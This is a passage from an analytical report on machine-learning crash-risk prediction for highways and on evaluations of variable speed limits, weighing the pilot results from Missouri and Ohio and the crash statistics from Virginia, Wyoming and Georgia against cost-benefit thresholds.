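Missouri tried a similar product on the interstates around St. Louis. *I-270 Predictive Layered Operations Initiatives* (WSP, 2024) reports the results. WSP, an engineering firm, evaluated the pilot for the Missouri Department of Transportation and had also supported the project throughout. The software drew "crash risk areas" on a map for control-room staff, each lasting three hours at first. In eight months spread over 2022 and 2023, WSP checked how many of the displayed areas had a crash in them, in the right direction of travel, while they were active.

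The share was 1.4% in February 2022 and between 3.4% and 5.4% in the next six checks. It rose to 10.9% in October 2023, after the vendor had cut the windows from three hours to one and reduced the number of areas.

That jump is more impressive than it looks, because a crash has less time to happen in an area that lasts one hour than in one that lasts three. But it covers only one month, and the vendor may have achieved it by dropping areas where crashes did occur. WSP's figure is precision, which doesn't measure how many crashes the software missed or how much better than chance it did. WSP calls it "accuracy", the word that Wang and colleagues use for a different measure, so the 82% accuracy reported for Florida's model can't be compared with the 10.9% reported for Missouri's.

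WSP also noticed that for a long time the map showed no risk areas on most of I-44, one of the largest and busiest interstates in the region. The algorithm looked for clusters of past crashes, and those on I-44 were more scattered. Until risk areas were added, it could not have predicted a crash on those stretches, regardless of traffic conditions. This suggests that the product relied heavily on each location's crash history, much as a long-run ranking does. The vendor added more risk areas on I-44 near the end of the project.

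The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the same pilot, *Machine Learning Tool Accurately Predicted 86 Percent of Incidents* (2025), gives a very different impression. The 86% figure comes from 922 "predictions" in July 2023, of which 790 were correct. According to WSP, 5.4% of the crash risk areas had a crash that month.

The 86% almost certainly comes from another part of the project, in which software watched roadside cameras and alerted staff to stopped vehicles, pedestrians or slow traffic. The federal summary attributes a rise in false positives to a change in camera settings, and WSP describes the same problem with the camera software. If so, the figure describes detection of events that had already happened. That success rate is useful for detection, but an agency that bought a crash-prediction tool because of this headline would be disappointed.

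### Ohio's Road Risk Score

Ohio's prototype covers far more road than the Florida and Missouri products, and its developers built it differently. Hegemier and colleagues describe a model trained on more than 760,000 crashes across over 1.3 million road segments, from 2020 to November 2022. For each segment, the developers combined crash reports with hourly records of conditions such as traffic speed and visibility.

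They then divided the map into one-mile squares and trained a separate model for each, so the weights can differ from place to place. For example, snow can count for more in a rural square where past crashes happened in blowing snow than it does in the city. The software makes a prediction for every third of a mile, and each prediction draws on several neighbouring squares.

The prototype's main output is the expected number of crashes per mile per hour on each segment, for every hour of the next 30 days and every quarter-hour of the next hour. Traffic and weather can't be known three weeks ahead, so the later forecasts presumably rely on the calendar and the road's history. The near-term forecasts also use live speeds, hard braking, weather, roadworks and reports from Waze. At first, crash history was the main factor in high scores, and the developers added more of the live data over the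 following year.

The software turns the forecast into a score from 0 to 1 for the dashboard. Hegemier and colleagues call this score the probability of an incident, but they also explain that a score of 0.95 or more puts a segment in the riskiest 1% of all roads and times. The score is therefore a ranking, and reading 0.95 as a 95% chance of a crash would be badly wrong.

#### The December 2022 test

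The developers first tested the model on data from December 2022, a month they had kept out of the training data. This avoids the weakness of the random split that Han and colleagues used in Florida. The developers classed segments with a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. At any given hour, about 4% of segments were high risk, and about 20% of crashes happened on them.

The shortcut gives a lift of 20 / 4, or 5, so a crash was five times as likely on a high-risk segment as on an average one. Hegemier and colleagues write that it was three times as likely as on segments that were not high risk. That comparison should give a factor larger than 5. The other 96% of segment-hours had 80% of the crashes, so the ratio is (20 / 4) ÷ (80 / 96), which is 6. To get 3, the model would have had to flag nearly 8% of segment-hours. Perhaps the 4% is a loose average, or perhaps the 3 comes from a calculation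 that allows for something else, such as the length of the segments. Until the developers explain it, the safest summary is that the factor is between 3 and 6.

Even the higher figure leaves a crash very unlikely. The training data contain about one crash per 44,000 segment-hours. If December 2022 was similar, a lift of 5 means that roughly one in 9,000 high-risk segment-hours had a crash. Hegemier and colleagues intend the system to point staff towards areas of higher risk, not to predict the exact time and place of a crash, and they describe its predictive power as moderate.

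Ohio's 5 can't be compared directly with Florida's 1.3 or 1.9. WayCare's model had to choose among windows on one very busy road. Ohio's model ranked all kinds of road together, so it can get a good deal of lift just by scoring a city freeway above a country lane, or rush hour above 3 a.m. An engineer could do much of that with a traffic count and a list of past crashes. An operator needs to know how much a live score improves on the usual risk for that road at that hour.

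A direct way to find out how much the live data have added would be to rank the segments by their average crash rate for each hour of the week, flag the top 4%, and see what share of crashes they contain. The live data would have added almost nothing if that share were 18%, but a lot if it were 8%. Hegemier and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem and write that the next version should compare each road with similar roads instead of modelling them all together.

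#### The summer 2025 test

After the prototype had been running for several months, the team compared its scores with crash reports from June and July 2025. Of the 70 severe crashes on roads with a score available, about a third were on segments with a score of at least 0.5.

The evaluation doesn't include the share of segment-hours flagged during those two months, so there is no way to work out the lift or tell whether a third is a better result than the 20% of December 2022. If the share was still 4%, the lift was about 8, which would be a marked improvement. If it had risen to 15%, the lift was only about 2. The share may have changed, because the developers had been adding live data since the first test.

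The sample is also small. A third of 70 is about 23 crashes, so the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 45%. The two tests may count different things, since the first covers all crashes and the second only severe ones.

The project's own targets were easy to meet. One was that crashes had occurred on days when the prototype gave a route a high risk score, and they had. The state has a few hundred thousand crashes a year, so a model that picked roads at random would also have met this target.

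#### The planned second stage

Ohio wants to extend the system to all the roads its transport department maintains. Hegemier and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the department would start "once authorized". They put the cost, including the airbag alerts as well as the risk score, at $14.4 million over 36 months.

The score would go directly into the control room's main software, which could then respond to high-risk roads automatically. The developers also want to add data on road-surface temperature, types of lane closure, emergency calls and traction-control activations in cars. They suggest giving severe crashes more weight than minor ones to bring the model closer to the state's safety goals.

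The developers also propose updating the score more often. The prototype works in 15-minute steps, which is slow for a queue that forms in five. Updating the whole state almost continuously would take too much computing, so a second, smaller model would detect where speeds, pavement temperature or roadworks are changing quickly and trigger new scores there first. The developers argue that such changes often come before crashes and create the kind of queue that formed at Etna. This is sensible, but it adds another way for the system to fail, because a corridor that the smaller model misses will keep an old score.

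The team plans to judge the model itself mainly by comparing how often crashes happen on high-, medium- and low-risk roads. The comparison will be informative only if the team also publishes how much of the network falls into each group. The budget for performance measurement is $300,000, about 2% of the total.

Hegemier and colleagues calculate that the project would pay for itself within seven years if it turned five fatal or serious crashes a year into minor ones, saving a little over $400,000 per crash. Five is a small number compared with the average of 1,161 fatal crashes a year in Ohio from 2020 to 2024. But they assume that someone could use the score to make a crash less severe, which neither test measured.

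### A European project

idw's *Verkehrsunfallrisiken mit Künstlicher Intelligenz vorhersagen und damit Unfälle verhindern* (2026), a German press release of 13 November, announces ROAD4SAFE, a project that started in Vigo, Spain, in October with €5 million from the European Union. The partners, which include universities, road operators and companies, plan to combine data from connected vehicles, roadside sensors, weather and past crashes to predict risks in real time and help drivers and others respond. Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany will work on how to present the warnings to drivers and on the legal questions. The partners plan pilot studies but have no results yet.

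## When a warning justifies action, and which action

Most of Florida's alarms were false, and in Ohio only about one in 9,000 high-risk segment-hours had a crash. Acting on such warnings can still make sense if the action is cheap enough and prevents enough crashes. An action pays when

p × e × C > A

where p is the probability of a crash in the window if nobody acts, e is the share of those crashes that the action prevents, C is the average cost of a crash, and A is the cost of acting. Dividing by e × C gives the lowest probability at which the action pays:

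p* = A / (e × C)

This is the right alarm threshold for that action. It is a probability, so an agency with a ranking, like Ohio's score, has to convert it to a probability first, for instance by counting how often crashes followed past scores at a given level. The count should cover a narrow band of scores. If crashes follow 5% of all alarms above 0.9, they may follow only 2% of those between 0.90 and 0.92. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.92 would drop only the alarms in that band, so the agency should compare p* with the 2%.

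Acting on a warning takes staff time, delays drivers who slow down, and may reduce trust in the signs. In its briefing *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), the US Department of Transportation tells grant applicants to count harms like these as "disbenefits".

### A cheap action and a dear one

USDOT's guidance for applicants (2024) puts the average cost of a crash, in 2023 dollars, at $9,500 if it only damages property, $329,500 if it injures somebody and $14.8 million if it kills somebody. The department has since raised its value for preventing a death by only about 4%, partly because it now uses 2024 prices, so these figures are still close to current values.

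Suppose that of every 1,000 crashes on a busy freeway, 6 are fatal, 250 cause injuries and 744 only damage property. The average crash then costs about $180,000, and the 6 fatal crashes account for half of that. If only 2 were fatal, the average would fall to about $120,000 and every threshold below would rise by 50%.

The cheap action is a message on an existing sign. Wang and colleagues proposed "Reduce Your Speed" for Florida. If it takes $20 of an operator's time and prevents 1% of crashes, then

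p* = 20 / (0.01 × 180,000) = 1.1%

The dear action is to lower the speed limit on a two-mile stretch of I-95 from 3 to 6 p.m. Suppose 30,000 vehicles pass in one direction and slow from 60 mph to 50. Each loses 24 seconds, or 200 vehicle-hours in all. With USDOT's figures of 1.34 people per car at weekday peaks and $21.10 per person-hour, the delay costs about $5,700. If the lower limit prevents 15% of crashes, then

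p* = 5,700 / (0.15 × 180,000) = 21%

The sign message is justified at a probability about 19 times lower than the speed limit is, so a single alarm threshold will be wrong for at least one of them.

The thresholds also depend on the kind of crash the model predicts. If its alarms mostly come before low-speed collisions that only damage property, C is $9,500, and even the $20 message is justified only when the crash probability is at least 21%.

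Lost credibility is the hardest cost to estimate, and it may make a message that costs almost nothing to display too expensive to display every day. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agency shows the message 300 times a year, and drivers become so much less attentive to all its signs that warnings of real queues prevent one fewer crash. Each display then costs another $600, and the threshold for showing the message rises from 1.1% to 34%.

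Wang and colleagues set a separate trigger for each action but did not calculate costs. Any alarm would put the message on the signs and send patrol trucks past more often. A police car with flashing lights would stay for the full three hours only if a crash had happened in the previous nine hours. Otherwise, police would be optional or would leave sooner. Requiring a recent crash helps only if alarms that follow one are correct more often than other alarms. The test results don't show whether they are, because they are broken down by time of day and not by recent crashes.

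### What the model adds to a timetable

An agency could also act at the same time every day, without a model. In the Florida test on I-95, 47 of the 361 afternoon windows (13.0%) contained a crash. Of the model's 160 afternoon alarms, 28 (17.5%) were correct. Acting every afternoon would have covered all 47 crash windows instead of 28, but would have required acting more than twice as often.

The other 201 afternoon windows, where the model raised no alarm, contained 19 crash windows, or 9.5%. The model therefore divided afternoons with an average risk of 13% into a group at 17.5% and a group at 9.5%. This split can change a decision only if the action's threshold lies between the two groups' risks. Both groups are above the sign message's threshold of 1.1%, so by this arithmetic it is worth showing every afternoon, leaving credibility aside. Neither group reaches the 21% threshold for the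 speed limit.

The table shows how the best policy changes with the share of crashes that the lower limit prevents, if everything else stays the same.

| Share of crashes prevented | Probability needed | Best policy, 3–6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21% | Leave the limit alone |
| 20% | 16% | Lower it during alarms |
| 30% | 11% | Lower it during alarms |
| 40% | 8% | Lower it every afternoon |

The model is useful in the middle two rows, but even there the evidence is limited. With only 28 correct alarms, the true figure could be from about 12% to 24%.

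Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a stationary police car reduces crashes by 9%. If posting a car for three hours costs $300, as assumed here, it is justified wherever the chance of a crash exceeds about 2%, which includes every zone every afternoon. No police force has that many cars to spare, and a car posted in one zone can't prevent crashes in another. The agency therefore needs to rank zones by risk, and even a weak model can help with that. Sending a car to a zone with an alarm instead of a random zone raises the chance of a crash there from 13.0% to 17.5%. Over 250 afternoons a year, that would prevent about one more crash per car.

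Some agencies already change speed limits on something close to a timetable. On Interstate 670, according to Hegemier and colleagues, operators typically adjust the limit from 3 to 6 p.m. A live risk score for that road would have to outperform both this routine and any better timetable built from the road's crash records.

### Display times, lead times and alarm fatigue

In the I-95 example, about 1 in 480 of the five-minute model's alarms was correct. Lowering the speed limit for five minutes on 0.4 miles of road delays few people and costs about $31 at the afternoon volumes above, so p* is about 1 in 860. The alarms are correct more often than that, so on paper they justify lowering the limit.

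In practice, agencies can't run signs that way. Drivers need to see a consistent limit from one sign to the next, and a limit that drops and recovers within a minute or two affects few vehicles and confuses other drivers. Suppose the lower limit has to stay up for 15 minutes and cover two miles. The cost rises to about $470 and p* to 1.7%. If the risk is raised only in the flagged segment and only for five minutes, the chance of a crash anywhere in the two miles during the 15 minutes is about 1%, and lowering the limit costs more than it saves. If the risk stays that high over the full distance and time, the chance is about 3%, and lowering the limit saves more than it costs. A developer can measure how long a raised risk lasts and how far it extends, and an agency should ask for these measurements before it connects a model to its signs.

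Using two thresholds keeps the signs from switching back and forth when the score hovers around 0.9. For example, the lower speed limit could turn on when the score passes 0.9 and turn off only when it falls below 0.7. A minimum display time also limits how quickly the signs can change.

Short lead times rule out some actions. The I-4 model from 2004 uses readings that end five minutes before the crash. Central Florida's newer software needs 38 seconds to compute a score. If an operator then takes a minute to decide, and the sign is two miles upstream, drivers doing 60 mph take another two minutes to reach the danger. That leaves about 80 seconds, and drivers who had already passed the sign get no warning. A patrol truck ten miles away needs at least ten minutes on a clear road, so it would arrive too late. Three-hour windows suit patrols better, and Ohio's 30-day forecasts might help with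 staff rosters.

Operators can handle only so many alarms, and those who have seen many false ones respond more slowly or stop responding (alarm fatigue). At nearly 2,500 alarms a day for one road, checking each for 30 seconds would take an operator about 21 hours a day. The commercial model's three-hour windows would produce only about four alarms a day on the same road, and about one correct alarm every day and a half.

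FHWA, the federal highway agency, judges incident-detection systems by correct detections, missed incidents, false alarms and the delay before a report. A false alarm from one of these systems may require only a glance at a camera. But a correct crash prediction can look like a false alarm, because the operator may have acted on it and prevented the crash. Operators who judge the software by what they see would therefore lose trust in even a good model.

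It would help if the software raised one alert per event instead of repeating it. Central Florida's system computes 720 scores after each crash, any of which could trigger a warning. It would also help if the software showed why a score is high. Ohio's prototype lists the factors with the most influence at that moment, and on an icy day the weather may outweigh the crash history. An operator can then check whether the road is icy.

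### Matching the action to the kind of crash

The reason for a high score matters because different crashes need different actions. A score of 0.95 may mean the same risk on a frozen bridge as at a crowded on-ramp, but ramp meters will not help on the ice. The table gives the main pairings, and its times are rough estimates.

| What goes wrong | Actions that address it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
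| Fast traffic reaches the end of a queue | Queue warnings, lower limits upstream, a truck with a message board behind the queue | Minutes for signs, longer for a truck |
| Ice, rain, fog or dust reduces grip or visibility | Lower limits, messages that name the hazard, road treatment | Minutes for signs, hours for treatment |
| Vehicles merge or change lanes in dense traffic | Ramp meters, lane control signs, route diversion | Minutes |
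| A crash leaves a queue or blocked lane | Faster clearance, patrol trucks, protection for the queue | Minutes, if a truck is near |

Measured speeds are usually enough to justify acting on a queue, without a prediction. A forecast is more useful for placing equipment before the queue forms, as Texas did when it chose sites each night. Weather is probably the easiest case for acting early, because it affects long stretches of road at once and forecasts often give hours of notice.

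Merging is harder because the danger comes from how vehicles interact. Gayah (2006), in *Examining Route Diversion And Multiple Ramp Metering Strategies*, studied ramp meters and diversion as ways of reducing real-time crash risk on urban freeways. Diverted cars can also crash on their new routes, a risk that is easy to leave out when applying the rule above.

Secondary crashes differ from other crashes because the operator already knows about an earlier incident. Models like central Florida's could help the operator decide which queue to send a truck to or which incident to clear first.

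Agencies often choose an action to reduce congestion and expect it to improve safety as well. On I-95 in Virginia, an algorithm predicts congestion and sets a variable speed limit between 35 and 70 mph (USDOT, 2026). Florida's transport department, FDOT, chose two Orlando corridors for a simulation of variable speed limits, queue warnings and other controls because the corridors were congested and had unreliable travel times. The places with the worst delays may not have the worst crashes.

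### A predictor is not always a cause

When the spread of speeds is a model's strongest variable, reducing the spread may prevent crashes, but the model can't establish that it will. Prediction requires only the probability of a crash at a given spread, while choosing an action requires the probability of a crash if somebody changes the spread to that level. These probabilities differ whenever a third factor causes both the uneven speeds and the crashes.

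Mannering, Bhat and colleagues (2020), in *Big Data, Traditional Data and the Tradeoffs between Prediction and Causality*, argue that models that predict well may be bad at revealing causes, and vice versa. Their co-author Abdel-Aty's group built the I-4 models. In their example, crash records from a mountain pass show worse injuries in deep snow. The snow may be to blame, but many cautious drivers stay home, so those still on the pass may be unusually risky drivers. The estimated effect of snow therefore mixes the effect of the snow itself with the change in who is driving.

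A crash forecast for a snowy road can mix the danger of the snow with the riskiness of the people who still drive in it. This does little harm to the forecast as long as the same kinds of driver keep turning up, but it matters for choosing an action, because ploughing removes the snow and doesn't make the drivers any safer. The forecast can also fail if the mix of drivers changes. Mannering and colleagues point out that new safety features may cause this by making cautious people more willing to drive in bad weather. They know of no study that measures how much safe drivers avoid dangerous roads, so the bias from mixing the two could be large or small.

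The 2004 I-4 model treats steady flow downstream as a sign of danger. An agency could lower the model's risk score by releasing cars from the on-ramps in irregular bursts, but few engineers would expect that to make the road safer. The steady flow is probably a sign of dense traffic, and the bursts would leave the traffic just as dense.

Speed variation is a more plausible cause of crashes, because a driver who comes up on slower traffic has to brake. But it could also be a symptom of a stalled car on the shoulder or of drivers weaving towards an exit. In that case, lower speed limits might reduce the variation without removing the hazard.

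Many machine-learning studies rank variables by feature importance, which is how much the model relies on each one. Random forest studies often use Gini importance, which measures how much each variable helps the decision trees separate crash cases from the rest. Mannering and colleagues accept that such measures give some insight into a variable's influence, but not necessarily into causes.

There are other reasons not to choose an action from the variable-importance chart. If average speed and occupancy carry nearly the same information, the model may rely on either one, and a small change in the data can reverse their ranking. Some of the highest-ranked variables may be things nobody can change, such as the hour or the road's crash history. The chart also usually averages over all cases, so it may have little to do with the current warning. It also leaves out any variable missing from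 the data. Mannering and colleagues mention the distance from commuter routes to bars and taverns, which could matter for drunk driving but may not be in a crash database.

The evidence needed to act on a warning depends on the action. A patrol truck waiting near a likely crash site can shorten the response whatever the cause, so a good prediction is enough. A lower speed limit prevents crashes only if speed, or differences in speed, help to cause them, so an agency needs evidence from roads where the limit was changed. Mannering and colleagues disagree with purists who would rather have no prediction than one from a flawed causal model, and Mannering and colleagues are clearly right about patrols, at least.

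### The Orlando simulations

Abdel-Aty's group tested variable speed limits in simulated traffic on I-4, using its own crash models to score the risk. An early study, *Evaluation Of Variable Speed Limits For Real-Time Freeway Safety Improvement*, found that the limits made a section of the road safer. Abdel-Aty, Cunningham and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Variable Speed Limit Strategies for Real-Time Crash Risk Reduction on Freeways*, then compared their effects at different levels of traffic.

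They changed speed limits across the simulated network where upstream and downstream speeds differed a lot, to reduce the risk of rear-end and lane-change crashes. They also varied the length of the controlled stretch, using "homogeneous speed zones" to decide how far from a detector station the new limit should apply. They say they were the first to vary this distance when using variable speed limits.

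Variable limits lowered the modelled risk in free-flowing traffic and in traffic approaching congestion. They did not lower it effectively once the road was congested, which makes sense because a 45 mph limit doesn't slow drivers already moving at 20 mph. Some of the risk also moved, falling in one place and rising in another. This shift grew with congestion, although some ways of applying the limits were better at preventing it. The decision rule should therefore use the net share of crashes prevented across the whole road, including the places where risk rose.

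In the Florida test on I-95, the commercial model raised nearly all its alarms between 3 and 6 p.m., when a busy urban freeway is most likely to be congested. If the simulation is right that lower speed limits do least in congestion, queue warnings or patrols would be a better choice for many of these alarms.

In the simulation, the limits changed drivers' speeds, and the risk model computed a new score from those speeds. If uneven speeds merely accompany crashes, the limits will lower the score without preventing crashes. The programmer also decides how well simulated drivers obey the limits. FDOT's *Variable Speed Limit (VSL) Best Management Practice* reports that on I-4, where Florida installed variable limits in 2008, most traffic exceeded the limit by more when it was reduced than when it was at its normal level.

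Simulation is more trustworthy for the cost side of the rule, because traffic simulators are designed to estimate delay. Lee, Hellinga and Saccomanno (2006) combined a crash model with a traffic simulation to examine how the settings of an automatic speed limit affected crash potential and total travel time. An agency could use a simulator to replace the $5,700 guess above with an estimate for its own road, then look to real trials for the share of crashes prevented.

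### When the same place keeps raising alarms

If a model flags the same stretch week after week, the road itself may have a problem, such as a short merging lane, a sharp curve or a surface that drains badly. Missouri's product was likely to find places like these because it looked for clusters of past crashes.

Agencies can use the decision rule to compare a repeated action with a permanent one. At $5,700 an afternoon, lowering the limit every weekday costs drivers about $1.4 million a year in delay. USDOT's 2026 briefing recommends a discount rate of 7% and a life of at most 20 years for operational improvements. At that rate and a 20-year life, each $1 million of construction costs about $94,000 a year, so a permanent project costing up to about $15 million would be cheaper than the daily delay if it prevented as many crashes.

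Permanent road improvements might well prevent more crashes than lowering the speed limit during alarms, because they work at all hours and need no alarm. The I-95 site has about 330 crashes a year in each of its eight zones. Improvements that prevented 5% of them would avoid about 16 crashes a year per zone. Lowering the limit only during afternoon alarms, with the 15% effect assumed earlier, would avoid about four.

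An agency can log each alarm's location, hour, weather and leading factor to identify which alarms reflect a problem with the road itself. Repeated alarms at one ramp in all weather suggest a problem with the ramp, while alarms across the whole county whenever it snows suggest a need for more salt trucks. Ohio's prototype has a historical dashboard that could be a starting point for this log.

A stretch of road may also raise many alarms simply because it carries many cars. Before rebuilding it, engineers should compare its crash rate per vehicle with that of similar roads. If the rate is normal, the road may have no particular fault to fix, and patrols or queue warnings may be a better use of the money. If the rate is high, rebuilding may still take years to fund and complete, and the temporary action can reduce risk in the meantime.

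## Variable speed limits and their effect on crashes

The decision rule above depends on the share of crashes that an action prevents, which no prediction model can provide. The examples used 15% for a lower speed limit. Evaluations of real systems have found results ranging from a third fewer crashes to a fifth more. These systems all lower the limit for congestion, fog or winter weather, and none uses a crash-risk score, so the evidence only partly applies to an agency that wants to set speed limits using such a score.

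### How a lower limit can prevent a crash

Variable limits mainly target collisions at the back of a queue. Suppose a driver doing 70 mph sees traffic ahead crawling at 10 mph, reacts in 2.5 seconds and then brakes firmly, at 11.2 feet per second per second. Slowing to the queue's speed takes about 720 feet. From 45 mph, it takes about 350 feet. Signs that step the limit down over a mile or two should bring drivers to the queue at the lower speed.

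Lower limits may also prevent some stop-and-go traffic. *Benefits of Advanced Traffic Management Solutions* (Chambers, 2016), a thesis on a system in Oregon, describes how this traffic starts when a surprised driver brakes hard, the drivers behind do the same, and the slowdown travels upstream. Drivers who have already slowed a little don't need to brake as hard. Showing the same limit over every lane may narrow the speed gap between lanes, which makes changing lanes safer.

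The safety benefit of variable speed limits depends on drivers slowing down. Chambers cites a simulation by Hellinga and Mandelzys in which variable limits improved safety by 39% with very high compliance and by 10% with low compliance. Partial compliance could even do harm, because speeds vary more if half the drivers slow to 45 mph and the rest stay at 65.

On a foggy mountain stretch of I-77 in Virginia, drivers in fog were going far too fast to stop safely within the distance they could see, according to Gonzales and Fontaine's *Impacts of the I-77 Variable Speed Limit System* (2018). The engineers planning variable limits there feared that posting the safe speed would only widen the speed differences between vehicles, so they set limits between the safe speed and the speed people actually drove.

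Drivers generally obey mandatory limits better than advisory ones. Many systems abroad also use speed cameras, so their results may not carry over to American roads without cameras.

### Virginia's I-95

The best-documented American system covers 15 miles of I-95 northbound near Fredericksburg, Virginia, where summer weekend traffic regularly forms long queues. The state switched it on in June 2022. *Operational and Safety Effects of the I–95 Variable Speed Limit System* (Cho, Robartes and Fontaine, 2025) evaluated it for the state's transport research council. The system cost about $10 million and has 24 pairs of signs, each with a radar unit that records the speed of every passing vehicle. The limits are mandatory, but police made no special effort to enforce them, and state law did not allow speed cameras there.

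The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It identifies the state of traffic from speed, occupancy and the variation in volume in the left lane, which ramps disturb least.
2. It recommends a limit for each pair of signs, from 35 to 70 mph. In predictive mode it lowers the limit when traffic looks unstable but has not yet slowed. In reactive mode it lowers the limit because vehicles are already going slower than the posted speed.
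3. It smooths the recommendations along the road and over time. As drivers approach congestion, the limit drops by no more than 10 mph at a time.

Virginia's algorithm predicts congestion and does not estimate the chance of a crash. It treats large swings in volume as a sign that traffic is about to break down, but in the 2004 crash model for Orlando's I-4, large swings in volume at the downstream station meant less risk. Both may be right, since they cover different places and outcomes, but an agency could not substitute one for the other.

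#### Did drivers slow down?

To estimate how people would have driven in the same traffic without the signs, Cho and colleagues used about three months of radar data from early 2022, before the signs were on. They ran the algorithm on those data to find the limit it would have posted at each moment, then compared the speeds with those recorded later under the same posted limit.

The signs had little effect on speeds at the normal limits of 65 and 70 mph, or at 35 mph, when congestion was already slowing drivers. When they showed 45 or 55 mph, average speeds fell by up to 4 or 5 mph. Before activation, 38% of vehicles were travelling below 65 mph in traffic that would have triggered a 55 mph limit. After activation, 50% to 62% were, depending on the season, so 38% to 50% were still at least 10 mph over the limit.

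The signs showed a limit of 45, 55 or 60 mph less than 3% of the time and 35 mph nearly 5% of the time, averaged over all signs and hours. The system therefore had little time to change how people drove, though this time was important because it included the approach to the queue.

These results reflect favourable conditions, because Cho and colleagues excluded periods with roadworks, bad weather or faults. The system had 488 faults in 17 months, mostly communication failures at individual signs. Some faults left an old limit on display or caused the two signs of a pair to show different limits.

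#### Did crashes fall?

The published figures differ because they cover different periods. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System on I-95* (2024) compared about nine months after activation with the same months a year earlier and reported 13% fewer "fatal and serious" crashes. The department's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) used data only up to 20 February 2023 and reported a 22% fall in the rate of fatal and injury crashes. Cho and colleagues used a full year of data and found 13% fewer fatal and injury crashes, including those with minor injuries, but almost no change in total crashes.

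They also counted crashes on nearby stretches of I-95:

| Stretch of I-95 | Fatal and injury crashes, before → after | All crashes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound, with variable limits | 67 → 58 | 291 → 286 |
| Northbound, next 10 miles north | 61 → 86 | 262 → 322 |
| Northbound, next 10 miles south | 7 → 8 | 42 → 48 |
| Southbound, same 15 miles | 32 → 46 | 152 → 177 |

The fall from 67 to 58 is weak evidence on its own. If the signs had no effect and the underlying risk stayed the same, chance would produce a fall at least that large about one year in four.

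The result looks better when compared with neighbouring roads, where fatal and injury crashes rose by 40% in total. If the stretch with variable limits had seen the same rise, it would have had about 94 such crashes instead of 58, an estimated reduction of 38%. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be from about 5% to 60%. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a large construction project north of the site may have caused some of the extra crashes on the neighbouring roads.

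The change in crashes also varied along the corridor. In the middle section, where the back of the queue usually forms and drivers slowed the most, crashes fell from 133 to 85. In the southern section, where traffic reaches the system first, they rose from 39 to 79, mostly collisions that only damaged property. In the northern section they hardly changed. The system may have moved some crashes upstream, as Abdel-Aty's simulations for Orlando suggested can happen, but it rarely lowered the limit in the south, so the rise there may have another cause. Cho and colleagues do not explain the rise.

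Rear-end crashes fell from 178 to 159. Secondary crashes rose from 25 to 31, although the researchers had hoped they would fall. Bad weather may explain the increase. Eighteen of the 31 happened in rain, snow or fog, compared with 3 of the 25 the year before. Crashes of all kinds in such weather more than doubled, from 35 to 82, and the algorithm does not use weather data.

#### The $2.57 million

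Cho and colleagues valued a fatal or injury crash at $550,747 and a property-damage crash at $13,743. At those values, nine fewer fatal or injury crashes and four more property-damage crashes amount to a saving of $4.90 million. Delays cost drivers $2.33 million more than in the year before, leaving a net benefit of $2.57 million a year. At that rate the system would pay for itself in about four years, not counting maintenance and staff time.

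The researchers call the estimate "very preliminary", and it depends heavily on how many crashes the system prevented. With four fewer fatal or injury crashes instead of nine, the system would have made a small loss. If it prevented 36, as the comparison with neighbouring roads implies, the crash savings alone would be nearly $20 million.

The cost of delay is uncertain too. Most of it comes from Fridays, when the average trip through the corridor grew from 15 to 18 minutes. The researchers found no increase in traffic and no sign of longer queues spilling back from the north. The longer trips may be partly due to drivers obeying the lower limits and to crashes, since there were 13 more on Fridays than the year before.

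The evaluators concluded that the signs probably helped mainly by warning drivers of queues, and advised the state to consider cheaper queue warnings elsewhere. They also recommended another evaluation after three years of data.

### Wyoming, Georgia and Virginia's I-77

Agencies most often quote figures from FHWA's *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Variable Speed Limits* (2021). Researchers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute studied three systems using an interrupted time series, which compares a road with its own history. They fitted a trend to each road's monthly crashes, with a one-time step up or down when the signs came on, and used the step as the estimated effect. They left out the three or four months on either side of the activation date, when construction or novelty might have affected driving.

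For Wyoming and Virginia, the model estimates the odds that a stretch of road has at least one crash in a given month:

ln(odds) = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × signs on + other terms for traffic and road layout

The crash modification factor is exp(β₂). In Wyoming, β₂ was −0.422, which gives a factor of 0.66, or 34% fewer crashes. In the table of main factors, an asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 95% confidence level.

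| Crash type | Wyoming I-80 | Georgia I-285 | Virginia I-77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 0.66* | 0.71* | 1.23 |
| Fatal and injury | 0.49* | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| Rear-end | 0.35* | 0.65* | 1.78 |

(FHWA's summary gives 0.87 for fatal and injury crashes in Virginia, but according to its detailed results this is the factor for night crashes.)

#### Wyoming

The Wyoming signs cover a rural mountain stretch of I-80 with hard winters. Crashes there rose from 1,433 in the 57 months before activation to 1,943 in the 57 months after. The model still gives a 34% reduction because, in the model, crash risk was rising steadily throughout and the signs lowered it relative to that trend. This may be right, but a steeper estimated trend produces a larger estimated benefit, and there was no comparison road to check whether risk would have kept rising without the signs.

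The method also counts a month with ten crashes on one stretch the same as a month with one, so it misses changes in the number of crashes during a bad storm. Its odds ratio is close to a crash modification factor only when crashes are rare. Wyoming averaged about one crash per stretch every two months after activation, which is common enough for an odds ratio to make a reduction look larger than it is.

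#### Georgia

FHWA considers Georgia's result the most robust because the evaluation had a comparison group. In October 2014 the state put variable limits on the northern part of I-285, the ring road around Atlanta, and raised the maximum from 55 to 65 mph. It also raised the limit to 65 mph on the southern part, but without variable signs.

According to the model's coefficients, crashes rose by about 83% on the southern part after the change and by about 30% on the northern part. The 29% reduction is relative to the southern part (1.30 / 1.83 = 0.71), not to the number of crashes in the north before the change. Variable limits may well have prevented crashes that a plain 65 mph limit would have caused.

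The 83% jump is suspiciously large for a 10 mph change in the posted limit. The state supplied its crash records in two batches, one ending in 2014 and one starting in 2015, and the later batch has nearly twice as many crashes. A change in how the state recorded crashes could explain part of the jump. If that change affected both halves of the ring equally, the 0.71 figure would still be sound. The researchers also dropped 45 of 108 segments because they could not reliably separate ramp crashes from the rest, so the result may not apply near ramps.

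#### Virginia's fog system

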